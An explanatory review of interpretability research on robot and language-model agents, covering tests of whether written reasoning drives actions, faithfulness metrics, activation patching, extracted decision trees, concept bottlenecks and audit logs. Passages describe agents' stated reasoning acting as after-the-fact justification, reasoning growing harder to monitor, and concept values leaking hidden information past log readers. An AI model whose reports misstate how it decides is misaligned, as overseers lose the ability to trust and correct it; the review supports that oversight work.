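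Some robot models write out reasoning before they move. *RoboThink* (2026) describes several ways for text to influence a robot's movements. A separate language model can add its conclusions to the robot's instruction, or the robot model can learn to write its own reasoning first. *RoboThink* itself sends the language model's feedback through a channel that only the action module reads.

### Editing the reasoning

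In the equations above, the text so far can affect the action directly or through the written reasoning. The reasoning may therefore be a step between observation and action, or it may have no effect on the action, and the log looks the same in both cases.

An experimenter can test whether a robot's written reasoning affects its action by keeping the observation fixed and replacing the reasoning. Suppose a delivery robot writes "A dog went behind the van, so I will brake", and the experimenter changes this to "The pavement is clear, so I will go on". If the robot still brakes, the sentence did not determine the action. If it drives on, the sentence can control the braking. This doesn't show that the original sentence accurately described how the robot reached its decision, because the network may have reacted to the van and then written about a dog.

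Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, edited the written reasoning of a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, and of DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. In one scene the car approached a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model wrote that the light for straight traffic was green and that the car should accelerate. When the researchers substituted reasoning that called for a stop, the car slowed down. The average distance between the reference path and the best of six predicted paths fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02 metres. In one case, DeepThinkVLA wrote that it was holding a box of cream cheese while the arm was still reaching for the box. Correcting that sentence hardly changed the arm's movements.

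To correct reasoning on a larger scale, Karnik and colleagues trained a second model to monitor the robot model's reasoning. As the robot model writes, the second model estimates whether the finished reasoning will be correct. When the estimate is low, their method favours tokens that raise it. The robot model's weights stay the same, so any systematic change in its movements must result from the changed text.

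For Alpamayo, the share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9 to 90.0 percent. In the 300 most difficult of 888 simulated drives, the collision rate fell by 30.4 percent. The researchers had picked those drives because the unaided model strayed far from the reference path, so almost any second attempt would look better. But the method also did better than choosing the best of four unaided texts, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain. For DeepThinkVLA, the share of correct claims about what the arm was holding rose from 69.3 to 90.2 percent, but over 1,509 attempts the arm succeeded about as often as before.

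### One model, two results

DeepThinkVLA's reasoning does have some effect on its movements, however. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of objects in the model's instruction, its reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks in the same scene, so the model can tell which one to do only from language. The falls in success below are relative to unedited runs, with 600 attempts per condition.

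| Instruction | Reasoning | Fall in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong object | 20.8 |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 85.8 |
| Wrong object | Correct | 38.0 |

Supplying the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 points lost to the wrong instruction, and all ten tasks improved. Only the correct reasoning still specified the original goal, so this is strong evidence that the arm's movements depend on the reasoning. They also depend directly on the instruction. Wrong reasoning reduced performance less than a wrong instruction did, even when the wrong instruction came with correct reasoning.

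The exact sizes are less certain because inserting text works slightly differently from letting the model write it. When Trinh and colleagues inserted the same text the model had just written, one of the numbers for the first movement changed by 0.024, about a quarter of that movement's largest shift in position. They checked this in only one situation and did not measure its effect on success.

Trinh and colleagues changed which object the reasoning named, in tasks where the picture doesn't show which object to choose. Many of the corrections by Karnik and colleagues instead concerned facts that the cameras also show, such as whether the gripper is holding something. The movements may depend on the reasoning for the choice of object and on the picture for the state of the gripper. If so, whether a model's reasoning counts as faithful depends on which statement one edits.

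How far a robot's actions follow its reasoning also depends on the model. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment on another robot model, GraspVLA, in which the instruction and the reasoning described different tasks. The robot completed the task in the reasoning in 94.2 percent of attempts and never completed the one in the instruction.

### Reasoning by language-model agents

Language models that issue commands can depend even more heavily on their own text. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked. Neither model moved a locked file when it wrote its own reasoning. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104.

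In another version, the file's status changed partway through the history, so the agent had to work out the current status. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to follow the outdated status, moving the file in 17 pairs when it was locked and in 4 when it was unlocked. When given reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 39 pairs. With the reasoning held fixed, switching the history changed the action in at most two pairs, so nearly all the influence of the file's status passed through the written reasoning, as one would expect if the model needs that reasoning to work out the answer.

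Trinh and colleagues cite a similar argument by Emmons and others that if a model can't solve a task without writing, it has to show its work in the text. A model may be able to make an easy decision without writing, so the text may not show how it decided. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) reports that research from 2025 found that an agent's stated plans and reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications after the fact. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

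Researchers can easily misidentify the step at which an agent's actions diverge from its text. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) studied poker-playing agents and examined the step from reasoning to conclusion separately from the step from conclusion to action. When a program tried to find the conclusion in free text, the agents' actions seemed to contradict it in 22 to 26 percent of cases. When the agents had to mark the conclusion with a tag, the rate fell to 0.7 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner, so most of the apparent contradictions came from the program misreading the text.

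The agents' conclusions followed less reliably from their reasoning. In about a third of its interpretable errors, Haiku estimated the odds correctly and stated a rule, then drew a conclusion that broke the rule. Almost all of these errors were towards caution. They resemble the failures to combine known facts in the household and customer-service tasks, but here Haiku wrote down the facts and the rule alongside the wrong conclusion. The text can therefore determine an agent's action even when the argument in it does not determine the conclusion.

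Researchers also have less control when they edit activations instead of words. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents in small grid worlds described in text. When the researchers copied the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another, the action followed the copied text, but the activation edits they tried during the reasoning gave only limited control. The activations still matter, since the text can affect the action only through them. The edits may have missed the relevant directions, or later tokens may have restored what the edits removed.

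### Faithfulness and consistency

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that selects the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, a model could drive better because writing gives it more computation, even if the words misdescribe how it selects actions.

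Their strictest definition, mechanistic faithfulness, treats the written reasoning as a chain. It starts with a description of the scene, which leads to a justification, then to a planned manoeuvre and finally to the path. Overwriting one part must change everything after it accordingly, and the observation must have no other way of reaching the path. For the last part of the text, this means

$$p(a\mid do(w=w'),\,o)=p(a\mid w').$$

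This definition may be too strict for robots. Suppose the delivery robot writes "brake for the dog" and uses the camera image to judge how hard to brake. The sentence would be a real cause of the braking, but the robot would not meet the definition because the image also affects the movement directly.

Foutter and colleagues consider such edits impractical as a training goal, so they measure consistency instead. They check whether five pairs fit together: the scene and its description, the description and the justification, the justification and the manoeuvre, the manoeuvre and the path, and the justification and the path. A response passes only if all five do. A mechanistically faithful model would always pass, but a model can also pass if it computes its path some other way and writes an explanation that fits.

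One person compared the reasoning of two versions of Alpamayo, from before and after reinforcement learning, in 200 scenes. The later version often predicted better paths even where its reasoning had not improved or had become worse. The researchers then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to judge the five pairs. Its training labels came from another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human judges in 87 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the pair. The researchers used the critic's judgements as part of the reward for a driving model, which they trained on scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

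| What training rewarded | All five pairs consistent | Justification fits path | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 43.2% | 6.12 |
| Accurate paths | 43.4% | 59.1% | 4.17 |
| Accurate paths and reasoning like an expert's | 57.5% | 64.8% | 4.28 |
| Accurate paths and the critic's approval | 61.4% | 71.1% | 4.32 |

The critic raised consistency by 18 percentage points over training on paths alone and by 4 points over the best alternative, but made the paths slightly less accurate. Gemini supplied the critic's labels and graded the final test, so some of the gain may come from learning to match Gemini's grading. Even the best model's reasoning failed at least one check in nearly four of ten scenes.

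For a more direct test, the researchers used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes, then checked whether each model both recognised the hazard and changed its path because of it. The model trained with the critic passed in 7.6 percent of cases and Alpamayo in 4.6 percent, which the study reports as a 1.6-fold improvement. That is about five successes against three, which is very weak evidence of a difference. In one scene with a cyclist, the model trained on paths alone wrote that it should slow down and then sped up.

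### How an instruction reaches the movements

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, studied how the instruction affects a robot model's movements. They used attention knockouts, which stop information from passing from one group of a network's values to another. In π0.5, they blocked the exchange between text and pictures while the model processed its input, and blocked the action module's access to either one while it computed movements. The table gives the success rate over 200 attempts in each of four LIBERO task sets.

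| Blocked in π0.5 | Long tasks | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Movements reading text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Movements reading pictures | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Text and pictures reading each other | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| Text and pictures reading each other, and movements reading text | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |

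The results for LIBERO-Goal suggest that language matters more to π0.5 than Shi and colleagues conclude. They say the model relies mainly on a route from pictures to movements, which limits the role of language. Blocking the text while the model computed movements did no harm, but when text and pictures could not exchange information beforehand, success fell to about what a robot would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random. So the instruction does matter in this set, and it seems to reach the movements through the values for the pictures, which already contain information from the text.

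The long tasks show why knockouts need care. Blocking the exchange between text and pictures reduced success to zero, but also blocking the movements' access to text brought it back to 71.5 percent. Since a second cut can't restore missing information, the first cut probably disrupted the action module by giving it text values unlike any in its training, and the second cut then blocked those values. With both cuts in place, the instruction had no obvious way to reach the movements. The robot could still succeed because, as Trinh and colleagues point out, the scene largely determines the task in this set.

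OpenVLA, by contrast, failed every time when its movement outputs had no access to the text, but still completed 44 percent of the spatial tasks and 16 percent of the Goal tasks when they had no access to the pictures. A finding about the route information takes in one robot model therefore may not hold for another.

Painting the target object out of the picture lowered π0.5's average success by 76 points. Changing the object named in the instruction had less consistent effects. In one task, replacing "moka pot" with "frypan" cut success from 75 to 30 percent, while other replacements made little difference.

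### A fast approximation that fails in one model

Activation patching needs a separate run of the network for every place one wants to test. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore started with attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass:

$$\text{effect}\approx(a^{\text{clean}}-a^{\text{corrupt}})\cdot\nabla_{a^{\text{corrupt}}}M.$$

Here $a$ is the activations at one place, and $M$ is the error of the predicted movement compared with a human demonstration. The formula estimates how $M$ changes between the corrupted and clean values of $a$ by assuming that the slope at the corrupted value stays constant. Like the gradient maps that missed the wide van, the estimate is inaccurate where $M$ curves or levels off between the two values.

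The researchers corrupted the instructions for 10,000 recorded steps of the long LIBERO tasks. They substituted synonyms or more general words, reversed directions (such as "right" for "left"), named objects that were not in the scene, or left the instruction empty. They then ran activation patching on a selection of layers in the action modules to check the estimated effects. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7. For π0.5 it was 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

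The largest errors in π0.5 came from estimates with the wrong sign. In four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while patching changed the error by −0.05 to −0.35. Excluding estimates with the wrong sign raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they were not the only problem. Wulff and Cangelosi say that the general trends remain, with early layers mattering most. But they used the estimates to choose which layers to check, so they may have missed others that matter. Their detailed map of π0.5 is therefore much less reliable than their map of GR00T.

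Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and empty instructions, and weakly to objects that were not there. In the tasks with missing objects, the scene mostly determines what to do, and the researchers acknowledge that it may make up for an unclear instruction. The weak reaction therefore doesn't show that the models ignore the names of objects. The researchers also compared every movement with the original demonstration, so a robot that correctly went right after someone changed "left" to "right" would get a large error. The results show that the words affect the movement, but not that the model understands them.

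### Which parts of the picture matter to a robot

*Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the movements depend on different regions of the picture. Its method resembles the blur maps for Atari agents, but it blurs many randomly chosen regions at once and repeats this 100 times. A region's score is the average squared change in the movement over the runs in which that region was blurred. The method then takes the most influential regions, those that make up the top 10 percent of the total, and calculates what share lies on things irrelevant to the task, such as walls and reflections.

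The researchers trained π0.5 on some tasks and tested it on 41, 23 of which were new to it. Across tasks and five repetitions, the irrelevant share had a correlation of −0.77 with success, so the robot tended to fail more when irrelevant regions influenced it more. This was the strongest of five correlations the researchers calculated with different cut-offs. Unfamiliar tasks could also produce this correlation if they both make the robot fail and make its reactions to the background less orderly. Showing that dependence on the background causes failures would require reducing that dependence and checking whether success rises.

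Still, the measure is more informative than an ordinary saliency map because it makes a prediction about performance that could have failed. It also assumes that the robot has only one sensible movement available for each picture. If the robot could pass an obstacle on either side, blurring a corner of the picture might switch its path from left to right, and the average change would not distinguish this switch from a clumsy movement. Each map takes about five seconds to compute, compared with 0.08 seconds for a movement, so the method suits inspecting movements afterwards.

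### Web agents that act on missing buttons

The most detailed attempt to explain a realistic failure by examining a model's internals concerns agents that browse the web. Aghzal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, it received a list of the actions possible on the page and had to choose one. In 32.6 percent of 2,071 actions, it named an element that wasn't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist instead of clicking the available "Shop" link.

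A probe could predict these errors before the model began its answer. Given one invented and one valid action, it ranked the invented one as more suspect 80 percent of the time. The researchers then steered the model along the weights of a probe from the start of the element's description. This corrected up to 85 percent of the invented actions but turned 7 percent of the valid ones into invented ones. At those rates, the share of invented actions in the dataset would fall from about 33 to 10 percent, and the steering would have caused about half of the remaining errors. An action counted as corrected if it was on the list, so it might still be useless for the task.

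The steering works, but it does not explain why the model invents elements. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of JSON, the probe became much less accurate and the steering much less effective. The direction therefore reflects the list's format as well as whether the model is about to invent an element.

The search for the parts of the network responsible for the errors was also inconclusive. Disturbing single parts could make the model write invalid actions, but these were often meaningless strings, whereas the natural errors referred to sensible but missing "Search" boxes. The best adjustment of several parts together fixed only 8.9 percent of the errors and spoiled 2.4 percent of the valid actions. Features from sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary text were mostly unrelated to the behaviour.

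Tracing the error back to the input was somewhat more successful. Scrambling the list of actions reduced the probability of "Search" to 0.33, while scrambling the task description left it at 0.67. Restoring the original values in the last layer raised that probability by 0.36, but this layer is so close to the output that the result reveals little about where the network uses the list. The study also didn't identify which property of the list makes the model write "Search".

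For valid actions, the source of the choice varied from step to step. For about half of these actions, the agent had already used the same element. Scrambling the list had little effect in those cases, because the model could copy the element from its own history. The same could happen with the three copies of the address.

### Long runs and closed models

A chess network makes one prediction per board, but a language-model agent may write dozens of tokens for a single command and issue many commands in a run, and every token changes the input for the next. With a context of 10,000 tokens, a model with 28 layers has 280,000 places to patch for one prediction. The agent may also have made its decision much earlier than the prediction being tested, as the probe's success before the first token suggests. Testing only the moment when the agent names a missing button could miss the step at which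 it chose to search.

Patching also needs two runs that differ in one known respect. Jenner and colleagues could add a piece to a chessboard and leave everything else in place. Aghzal and colleagues tried something similar by taking the valid action the agent had chosen and deleting it from the agent's list. The agent invented an element in only 38 percent of cases. After a single step, the two runs had diverged too far to compare, because the new action had led to a different page with different options and a different history.

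One can avoid this by freezing the context at a chosen step and changing only one item in it. That can explain the next action given everything written so far, but not how the context was produced. If the agent noted a wrong address at step 3 and sent a parcel there at step 20, a trace of step 20 would correctly identify the note as the cause. Explaining the note requires another trace at step 3, where the context was different.

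The internal studies in this section all used models whose weights researchers could run themselves. With a closed model such as JEV, outsiders can only change the input, repeat runs and compare the text with the actions, as Wang did with Claude Haiku 4.5. If the owner shows only a summary of the reasoning, or gives users no way to replace it, outsiders can't run the editing test either. The monitor built by Karnik and colleagues needs only the observation and the reasoning text, so an outsider could use a similar one where the full text is available. To steer the reasoning as they did, an outsider would also need the model's next-token probabilities.

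## Agents built so that their decisions can be traced

The methods described so far work backwards from the actions of a finished agent. A designer can instead build the agent so that its decisions are easier to trace, by writing the policy as rules that people can read, making the network output labels for what it has detected before it acts, or having the software record the evidence for each decision. Agents built this way usually earn somewhat less reward, and many of these measures do not work on raw images or text.

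### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree's yes-or-no tests are easy to follow, but trees are hard to train by reward. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that an existing method failed even on cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They therefore train a network first, then use an algorithm called VIPER to copy it into a tree.

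The simplest way to copy a network is to record it in action and fit a tree to the recording. But suppose the delivery robot's network always keeps to the middle of the pavement. The recording then contains no example of what to do with one wheel at the kerb, and a tree that drifts there through small errors has nothing to go by. VIPER avoids this by collecting examples wherever the tree itself ends up:

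1. Let the current policy control the agent and record the states it reaches. In the first round this is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state $s$ the weight $V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$. This is the reward the network expects if it acts as usual, minus the reward it expects after the worst possible action.
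4. Draw a new set of examples in which states appear in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to it with a standard algorithm.
5. Repeat, and keep the tree that does best in validation.

Suppose a child steps in front of the robot. The network predicts a reward of 4 for braking and −20 for driving on, so the state has a weight of 24. On an empty pavement, it predicts 8.0 for driving on and 7.5 for braking, which gives a weight of 0.5. The first state is then 48 times as likely to be drawn, and the fitting algorithm uses most of its tests to choose the right action in such states.

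Bastani and colleagues use an artificial task to show why weights are needed. In this task, a policy that copies the network in nearly every state earns nothing because its rare mistakes forfeit all later reward, while a policy that disagrees with the network much more often earns almost the full reward. They also prove a performance guarantee for a similar weighted method, but the proof doesn't cover decision trees, so VIPER is a heuristic. One weakness is that a state gets a high weight whenever some action would be disastrous there, even if the tree would never choose that action.

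VIPER produced trees of fewer than 1,000 nodes that played perfectly at cart-pole, Pong and a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. These trees were about a tenth the size of those trained without weights. All the trees took named quantities, such as the ball's position and speed, as input instead of pixels.

It is also possible to prove how a tree of this kind will behave. In the simplified Pong, the tree and the rules of the game can be written as a long list of linear conditions. A program searched these for a starting position in the upper half of the screen from which the player would miss the ball, and found one, although the tree had a perfect score in play. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer, so the proof that the tree never loses holds for a slightly easier game.

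### When the tree explains the agent

Suppose the delivery robot's makers extract a decision tree that picks the same action as the network in 97 percent of the situations they try. The robot brakes beside a van, and the tree's path is "obstacle within two metres, speed above walking pace, so brake". If the network controls the robot, the tree has only predicted the braking, possibly from facts the network didn't use. In the other 3 percent of situations, the tree's path leads to an action the robot didn't take.

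If the tree controls the robot, the path is the entire computation from named inputs to action. Anyone can change one input, follow the tests again and see whether the robot would still have braked. In a fairly balanced tree with 1,000 nodes, a path has about nine tests, so a single decision is readable even if the whole tree is too large to understand. The path does not show why the threshold is two metres instead of three, because that depends on the network's choices, which the tree copied.

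VIPER's weights let the tree differ from the network wherever the choice has little effect on reward, such as whether to pass a lamp post on the left or the right. This helps when the tree will replace the network, but it can make the tree a less accurate description of the network. Someone who asks why the network steered the robot to the right may get a wrong answer from a tree that would control the robot just as well.

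A readable program can also be used alongside a network. *MoËT* (2019) describes an earlier technique in which such a program acts as a shield and alternates with the original policy. To explain an action of this combined agent, one must first know whether the program or the policy produced it.

### Readable rules for continuous movements

VIPER's trees choose from a short list of actions, but a robot's motor commands can take any value in a range. An ordinary tree has to approximate a smooth movement with many small steps, and each of its tests uses only one input. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) allows tests on weighted sums of inputs, such as "0.7 times the angle plus 0.2 times the speed is at most 0.4". Each path ends in a linear formula for the movement instead of a fixed value.

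To collect examples, their method groups the states the network visits and adds small random changes to typical ones, so that frequently visited states don't dominate. It then builds a tree, looking for tests that let two linear formulas, one for each side, match the network's movements most closely. Next, it merges neighbouring regions that one formula can describe and drops inputs that hardly matter. Like VIPER, it then runs the simplified tree and takes the network's action as correct where the two differ widely.

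One model had just two rules for driving a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. The first sets the acceleration to $0.8x+0.4$, where $x$ is the car's position, and the second sets it to $0.6x-0.5v-0.9$, where $v$ is its speed. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that these rules did as well as the original network.

ORCAID was tested on nine simulated control tasks, with results averaged over nine runs of each. The table compares it with ordinary trees on six of these tasks. Reward is relative to the original network's, error is the mean squared difference (in thousandths) from the network's movements, and size is a rough count of the numbers and conditions in the model.

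| Task | ORCAID: reward | Error | Size | Ordinary tree: reward | Error | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 98% | 17 | 24 | 99% | 20 | 185 |
| Swimmer | 90% | 59 | 62 | 95% | 58 | 2,384 |
| Double pendulum | 103% | 12 | 146 | 5% | 42 | 4,147 |
| Spacecraft landing | 90% | 71 | 316 | 39% | 102 | 4,099 |
| One-legged hopper | 89% | 51 | 720 | 17% | 56 | 4,238 |
| Two-legged runner | 78% | 51 | 3,215 | 47% | 72 | 6,032 |

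In the other three tasks, ORCAID's models earned between 80 and 92 percent of the network's reward. The hopper results show why fidelity and performance need to be measured separately. The two models' errors differ by less than a tenth, but one earns about five times as much reward as the other. Small errors at the wrong moment can make the hopper fall, and averaging over many states hides them.

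Lopez-Miguel and colleagues claim that ORCAID represents the original policy more accurately than existing methods. In their results, it was more accurate than ordinary trees in most tasks. Cubist, an older method that also combines rules with linear formulas, had a lower error than ORCAID in seven of the nine tasks and the same error in one. But ORCAID's models were smaller than Cubist's in every task, in one case by a factor of 45.

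The larger models may be hard to read. The model for the runner, a robot with 17 inputs and six motors, has 3,215 parts. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had language models rate the clarity of the rules and left testing with people for future work.

Extracted rules can be useful even if the network stays in control. A simulated swimmer's body is symmetrical, so a rule for one bend should also work for its mirror image. When the researchers mirrored some of ORCAID's rules and let them override the network, the swimmer's reward often rose, by up to 4.2 percent. The network had apparently not fully learned the symmetry, and the rules helped locate the positions where it underperformed.

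### Policies that must name what they see

Trees and rules need inputs with names, which a camera does not supply. A concept bottleneck fills this gap by splitting the policy in two. The first part turns the observation into values for a fixed list of concepts, such as "dog ahead" or "pavement wet", and the second part chooses an action from these values alone:

$$\hat c_t = g(o_t), \qquad a_t \sim f(\hat c_t).$$

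To train both parts together, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) adds a penalty for wrong concept values to the usual measure of error based on reward:

$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda\sum_j L_j(c_j,\hat c_j).$$

Here $c_j$ is the correct value of concept $j$, $\hat c_j$ is the network's estimate, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

This arrangement can let extra information leak through the concept values. Suppose the list has an entry for dogs but none for wet pavement, and the robot should brake earlier in the wet. The first part of the network could give "dog ahead" a value of 0.92 on dry days and 0.90 on wet ones. Anyone reading the log would see a probable dog both times, while the second part uses the difference to decide when to brake. The usual penalty, $-\ln \hat c$, is only 0.022 higher for the lower value. Training will favour using the lower value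 on wet days if the earlier braking improves the rest of the training objective by more than $\lambda$ times that amount.

One remedy is to round every value to 0 or 1, but then the robot can't brake gently for something that might be a dog. Another is to train the first part on the concepts alone and then freeze it, so that reward can't shape the values. Some leakage may remain, because rain blurs the picture and lowers the network's confidence, and the second part can learn to use that drop. The makers can test for leakage by changing 0.92 to 0.90 on a dry day. If the robot brakes earlier, the value carries information beyond the concept it is named after.

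Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built Atari-playing agents that have several such stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. The next uses functions that people chose to compute relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds. A small network learns to act on these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree.

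The approach exposed a flaw in agents that play Pong. The opponent's paddle always follows the ball, so an agent can position its own paddle by watching the opponent instead of the ball. Saliency maps of ordinary image-based agents did not clearly show this, but when Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, these agents could no longer catch the ball. Named relations let the researchers remove the distance to the opponent's paddle from the list, which forced the agent to rely on the ball.

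In nine Atari games, the tree-based agents scored about as well as image-based agents or better. The comparison was uneven, so it doesn't show that policies can be made readable without losing performance. The tree-based agents received the objects and their positions from a separate tool, while the image-based agents had to learn to recognise them from pixels. People had also removed irrelevant concepts for the tree-based agents and, in some cases, added rewards to guide them.

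### A faithful record and a readable description

A designer could also leave the network unchanged and have software summarise its behaviour in rules. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, argues that passing one test of such a system is weak evidence that it would pass the others. Liu separately measures whether the record is intact, whether compression preserves it exactly, how many situations the rules cover, whether policies act alike, how well combined rules perform and whether value estimates are reliable.

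Liu trained eight cart-pole networks that differed only in their random starting point. The record of one training run has about 97,646 steps. Replaying the recorded actions reproduced every step exactly, and when Liu changed a single reward in a copy of a log, this replay check failed immediately. Such a record is accurate, but nobody can read it, and it doesn't cover states the agent never visited.

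To describe the agent's behavior, Liu divided each of the four measurements of cart and pole into four ranges, giving 256 combinations. A combination gets a rule if the agent took the same action there at least eight times and at least 70 percent of the time. This reduced each training run to between 100 and 145 rules, which are short enough to read. On average, the rules covered 48 percent of the steps in new episodes and matched their own network's action in 89 percent of those, so they correctly described only about four steps in ten.

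Liu also compared two of the agents. Of all the rules that either agent had, 58 percent were common to both, and the two rule sets recommended the same action in all 77 combinations they shared. But in 10,000 new states, the two networks chose the same action only 51.4 percent of the time, about as often as two coin tosses match.

One reason is that each rule covers a wide range of states, so two agents can match on a rule and still differ in most of those states. The rules also summarise everything the agents did during training, while the comparison used the finished networks. Each network almost always pushed in one direction when placed in states from the other's episodes, perhaps because the two balance the pole in different positions.

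A policy that combined the rules of all eight agents kept the pole up for an average of 206 steps out of a possible 500. The individual networks averaged 331, and choosing actions by averaging all eight networks' scores reached the full 500. Liu acknowledges this gap but points out that the rule-based policy can show which agent's rule decided each action and whether the others disagreed.

Forcing the networks to follow their own rules during training did not work reliably either. Three of the eight agents improved and five got worse, and the average fell from 327 to 272 steps. One reason is that a rule allows only one action, which therefore has a probability of 1. The training method uses the logarithm of that probability, which is then always zero, so the network learns nothing from the step. These results come from one author's work on very small networks, but the distinction between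 a faithful record and a faithful description applies to agents of any size.

### Linking a robot's decisions to evidence

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes a framework called TRACE that makes record-keeping part of the robot's decision process. The software links every object it detects to the sensor readings behind it. It then records what it infers from these objects, which actions it considered, why it chose one and what would have changed the choice. In one example, a simulated warehouse robot stops because a worker is 1.5 metres away. According to the log, the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least two metres away, and would have continued if the collision risk had been below 0.2.

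Temel reports that 493 of 500 decisions (98.6 percent) were fully traceable to sensor evidence. The test ran entirely in a simulation that Temel wrote, with 100 decision cycles in each of five situations, or 50 seconds of operation in total at ten decisions a second. Temel also set the failure rates for links and records, such as 3 percent for corrupted evidence links, so the result largely reflects these settings. Temel did not test a physical robot or have investigators use the logs, and the figures for competing methods are estimates.

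Temel's formula gives the share of factors in each decision that have a documented link to evidence. The 98.6 percent averages these shares, so it probably doesn't count decisions. In one situation the figure is 96.4 percent of 100 cycles, which can't be a count of whole decisions. The share of decisions that are fully traceable may therefore be lower than 98.6 percent. A second measure has a similar problem, since the study reports that 98.1 percent of decisions can be reconstructed but also that 23 of 500 can't, which would give 95.4 percent.

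That second measure only checks that the log contains an action, some alternatives and a reason, so a log with a false reason would pass. The log becomes a causal trace only if someone tests it, for example by placing the worker at 2.1 metres and checking that the robot slows down. If a neural network detects the worker, the log shows which sensor readings the network used but not why it classified them as a worker.

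TRACE adds only about 0.12 milliseconds to each simulated decision, but its records take a lot of storage. Temel estimates that a robot would produce 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes of them a day. Keeping six months of records for 100,000 robots would take more than 30 petabytes before compression.

### Where readable policies are enough

One argument for using only readable policies is that people can prove things about them. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call the lack of rigorous guarantees a major barrier to using neural policies, and find that larger and more expressive policies have made the problem harder. A proof can reveal failures that ordinary play does not, such as the missed ball in simplified Pong.

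A readable policy often loses little performance when the inputs are few and already named. VIPER's trees lost none in three small games, and ORCAID kept at least 90 percent of the network's reward in five of nine tasks. Bastani and colleagues cite earlier work for the argument that networks do better mainly because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. If so, copying a trained network into a readable policy should often preserve most of its performance. It is reasonable to expect designers to try a readable policy for tasks like these before they deploy a network.

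The results are weaker for more complex tasks. ORCAID's model of the two-legged runner lost 22 percent of the reward despite having more than 3,000 parts. That task has only 17 inputs, while a small colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288. A tree could test the brightness of individual pixels, but those tests would mean little to a reader, and moving a dog a few pixels to the left could change the path taken through the tree. The agents of Delfosse and colleagues avoid this problem only because another tool finds the objects.

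In language and open-ended tasks, nobody can list the relevant concepts in advance. An agent that handles late parcels may receive a request that fits none of its concepts, and a policy that takes only those concepts as input can't respond to anything they leave out. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that most work on concept bottlenecks assumes concepts that are easy to perceive, and leaves open what should count as a concept in reinforcement learning. These experiments either supplied named inputs or used small control problems, so it is unknown how much performance a readable policy would lose on language and open-ended tasks. Replacing the whole policy with readable rules isn't realistic for the language and robot models now in use.

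A mixed design is often more practical. The delivery robot could use a network to recognise dogs, vans and kerbs, and a tree to decide what to do about them. Its makers could then trace every decision exactly from the named objects to the brakes, provided the names carry no hidden information. If the robot braked for a plastic bag that the network had labelled a dog, they could see from the tree that the label caused the braking. They would still need saliency maps, probes and patching to find out why the network applied that label.

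## What a trace can and cannot say about an agent's reasons

Suppose the delivery robot brakes beside a parked van, and the customer waiting for the parcel asks why. The question could be about four different things, and each has its own answer:

| What the question is about | Answer | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A part of the memory that changed when a dog went by raised the score for braking | Resetting that part of the memory lowers the score |
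| Outcome | Braking prevented a collision with the dog | In a rerun of the same scene, the robot hits the dog if it goes on |
| Training | Going on in such situations led to collision penalties, which strengthened the weights linking the memory to braking | A robot trained without those penalties does not brake |
| The robot's own reason | The robot represented a dog behind the van and a collision if it went on, and this made it brake | Editing either representation changes the action to match |

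A causal trace of the network covers the mechanism and can provide some of the evidence for the robot's own reason. It doesn't cover the outcome, which depends on what happens in the street after the robot acts, or the training, which ended before the robot set out.

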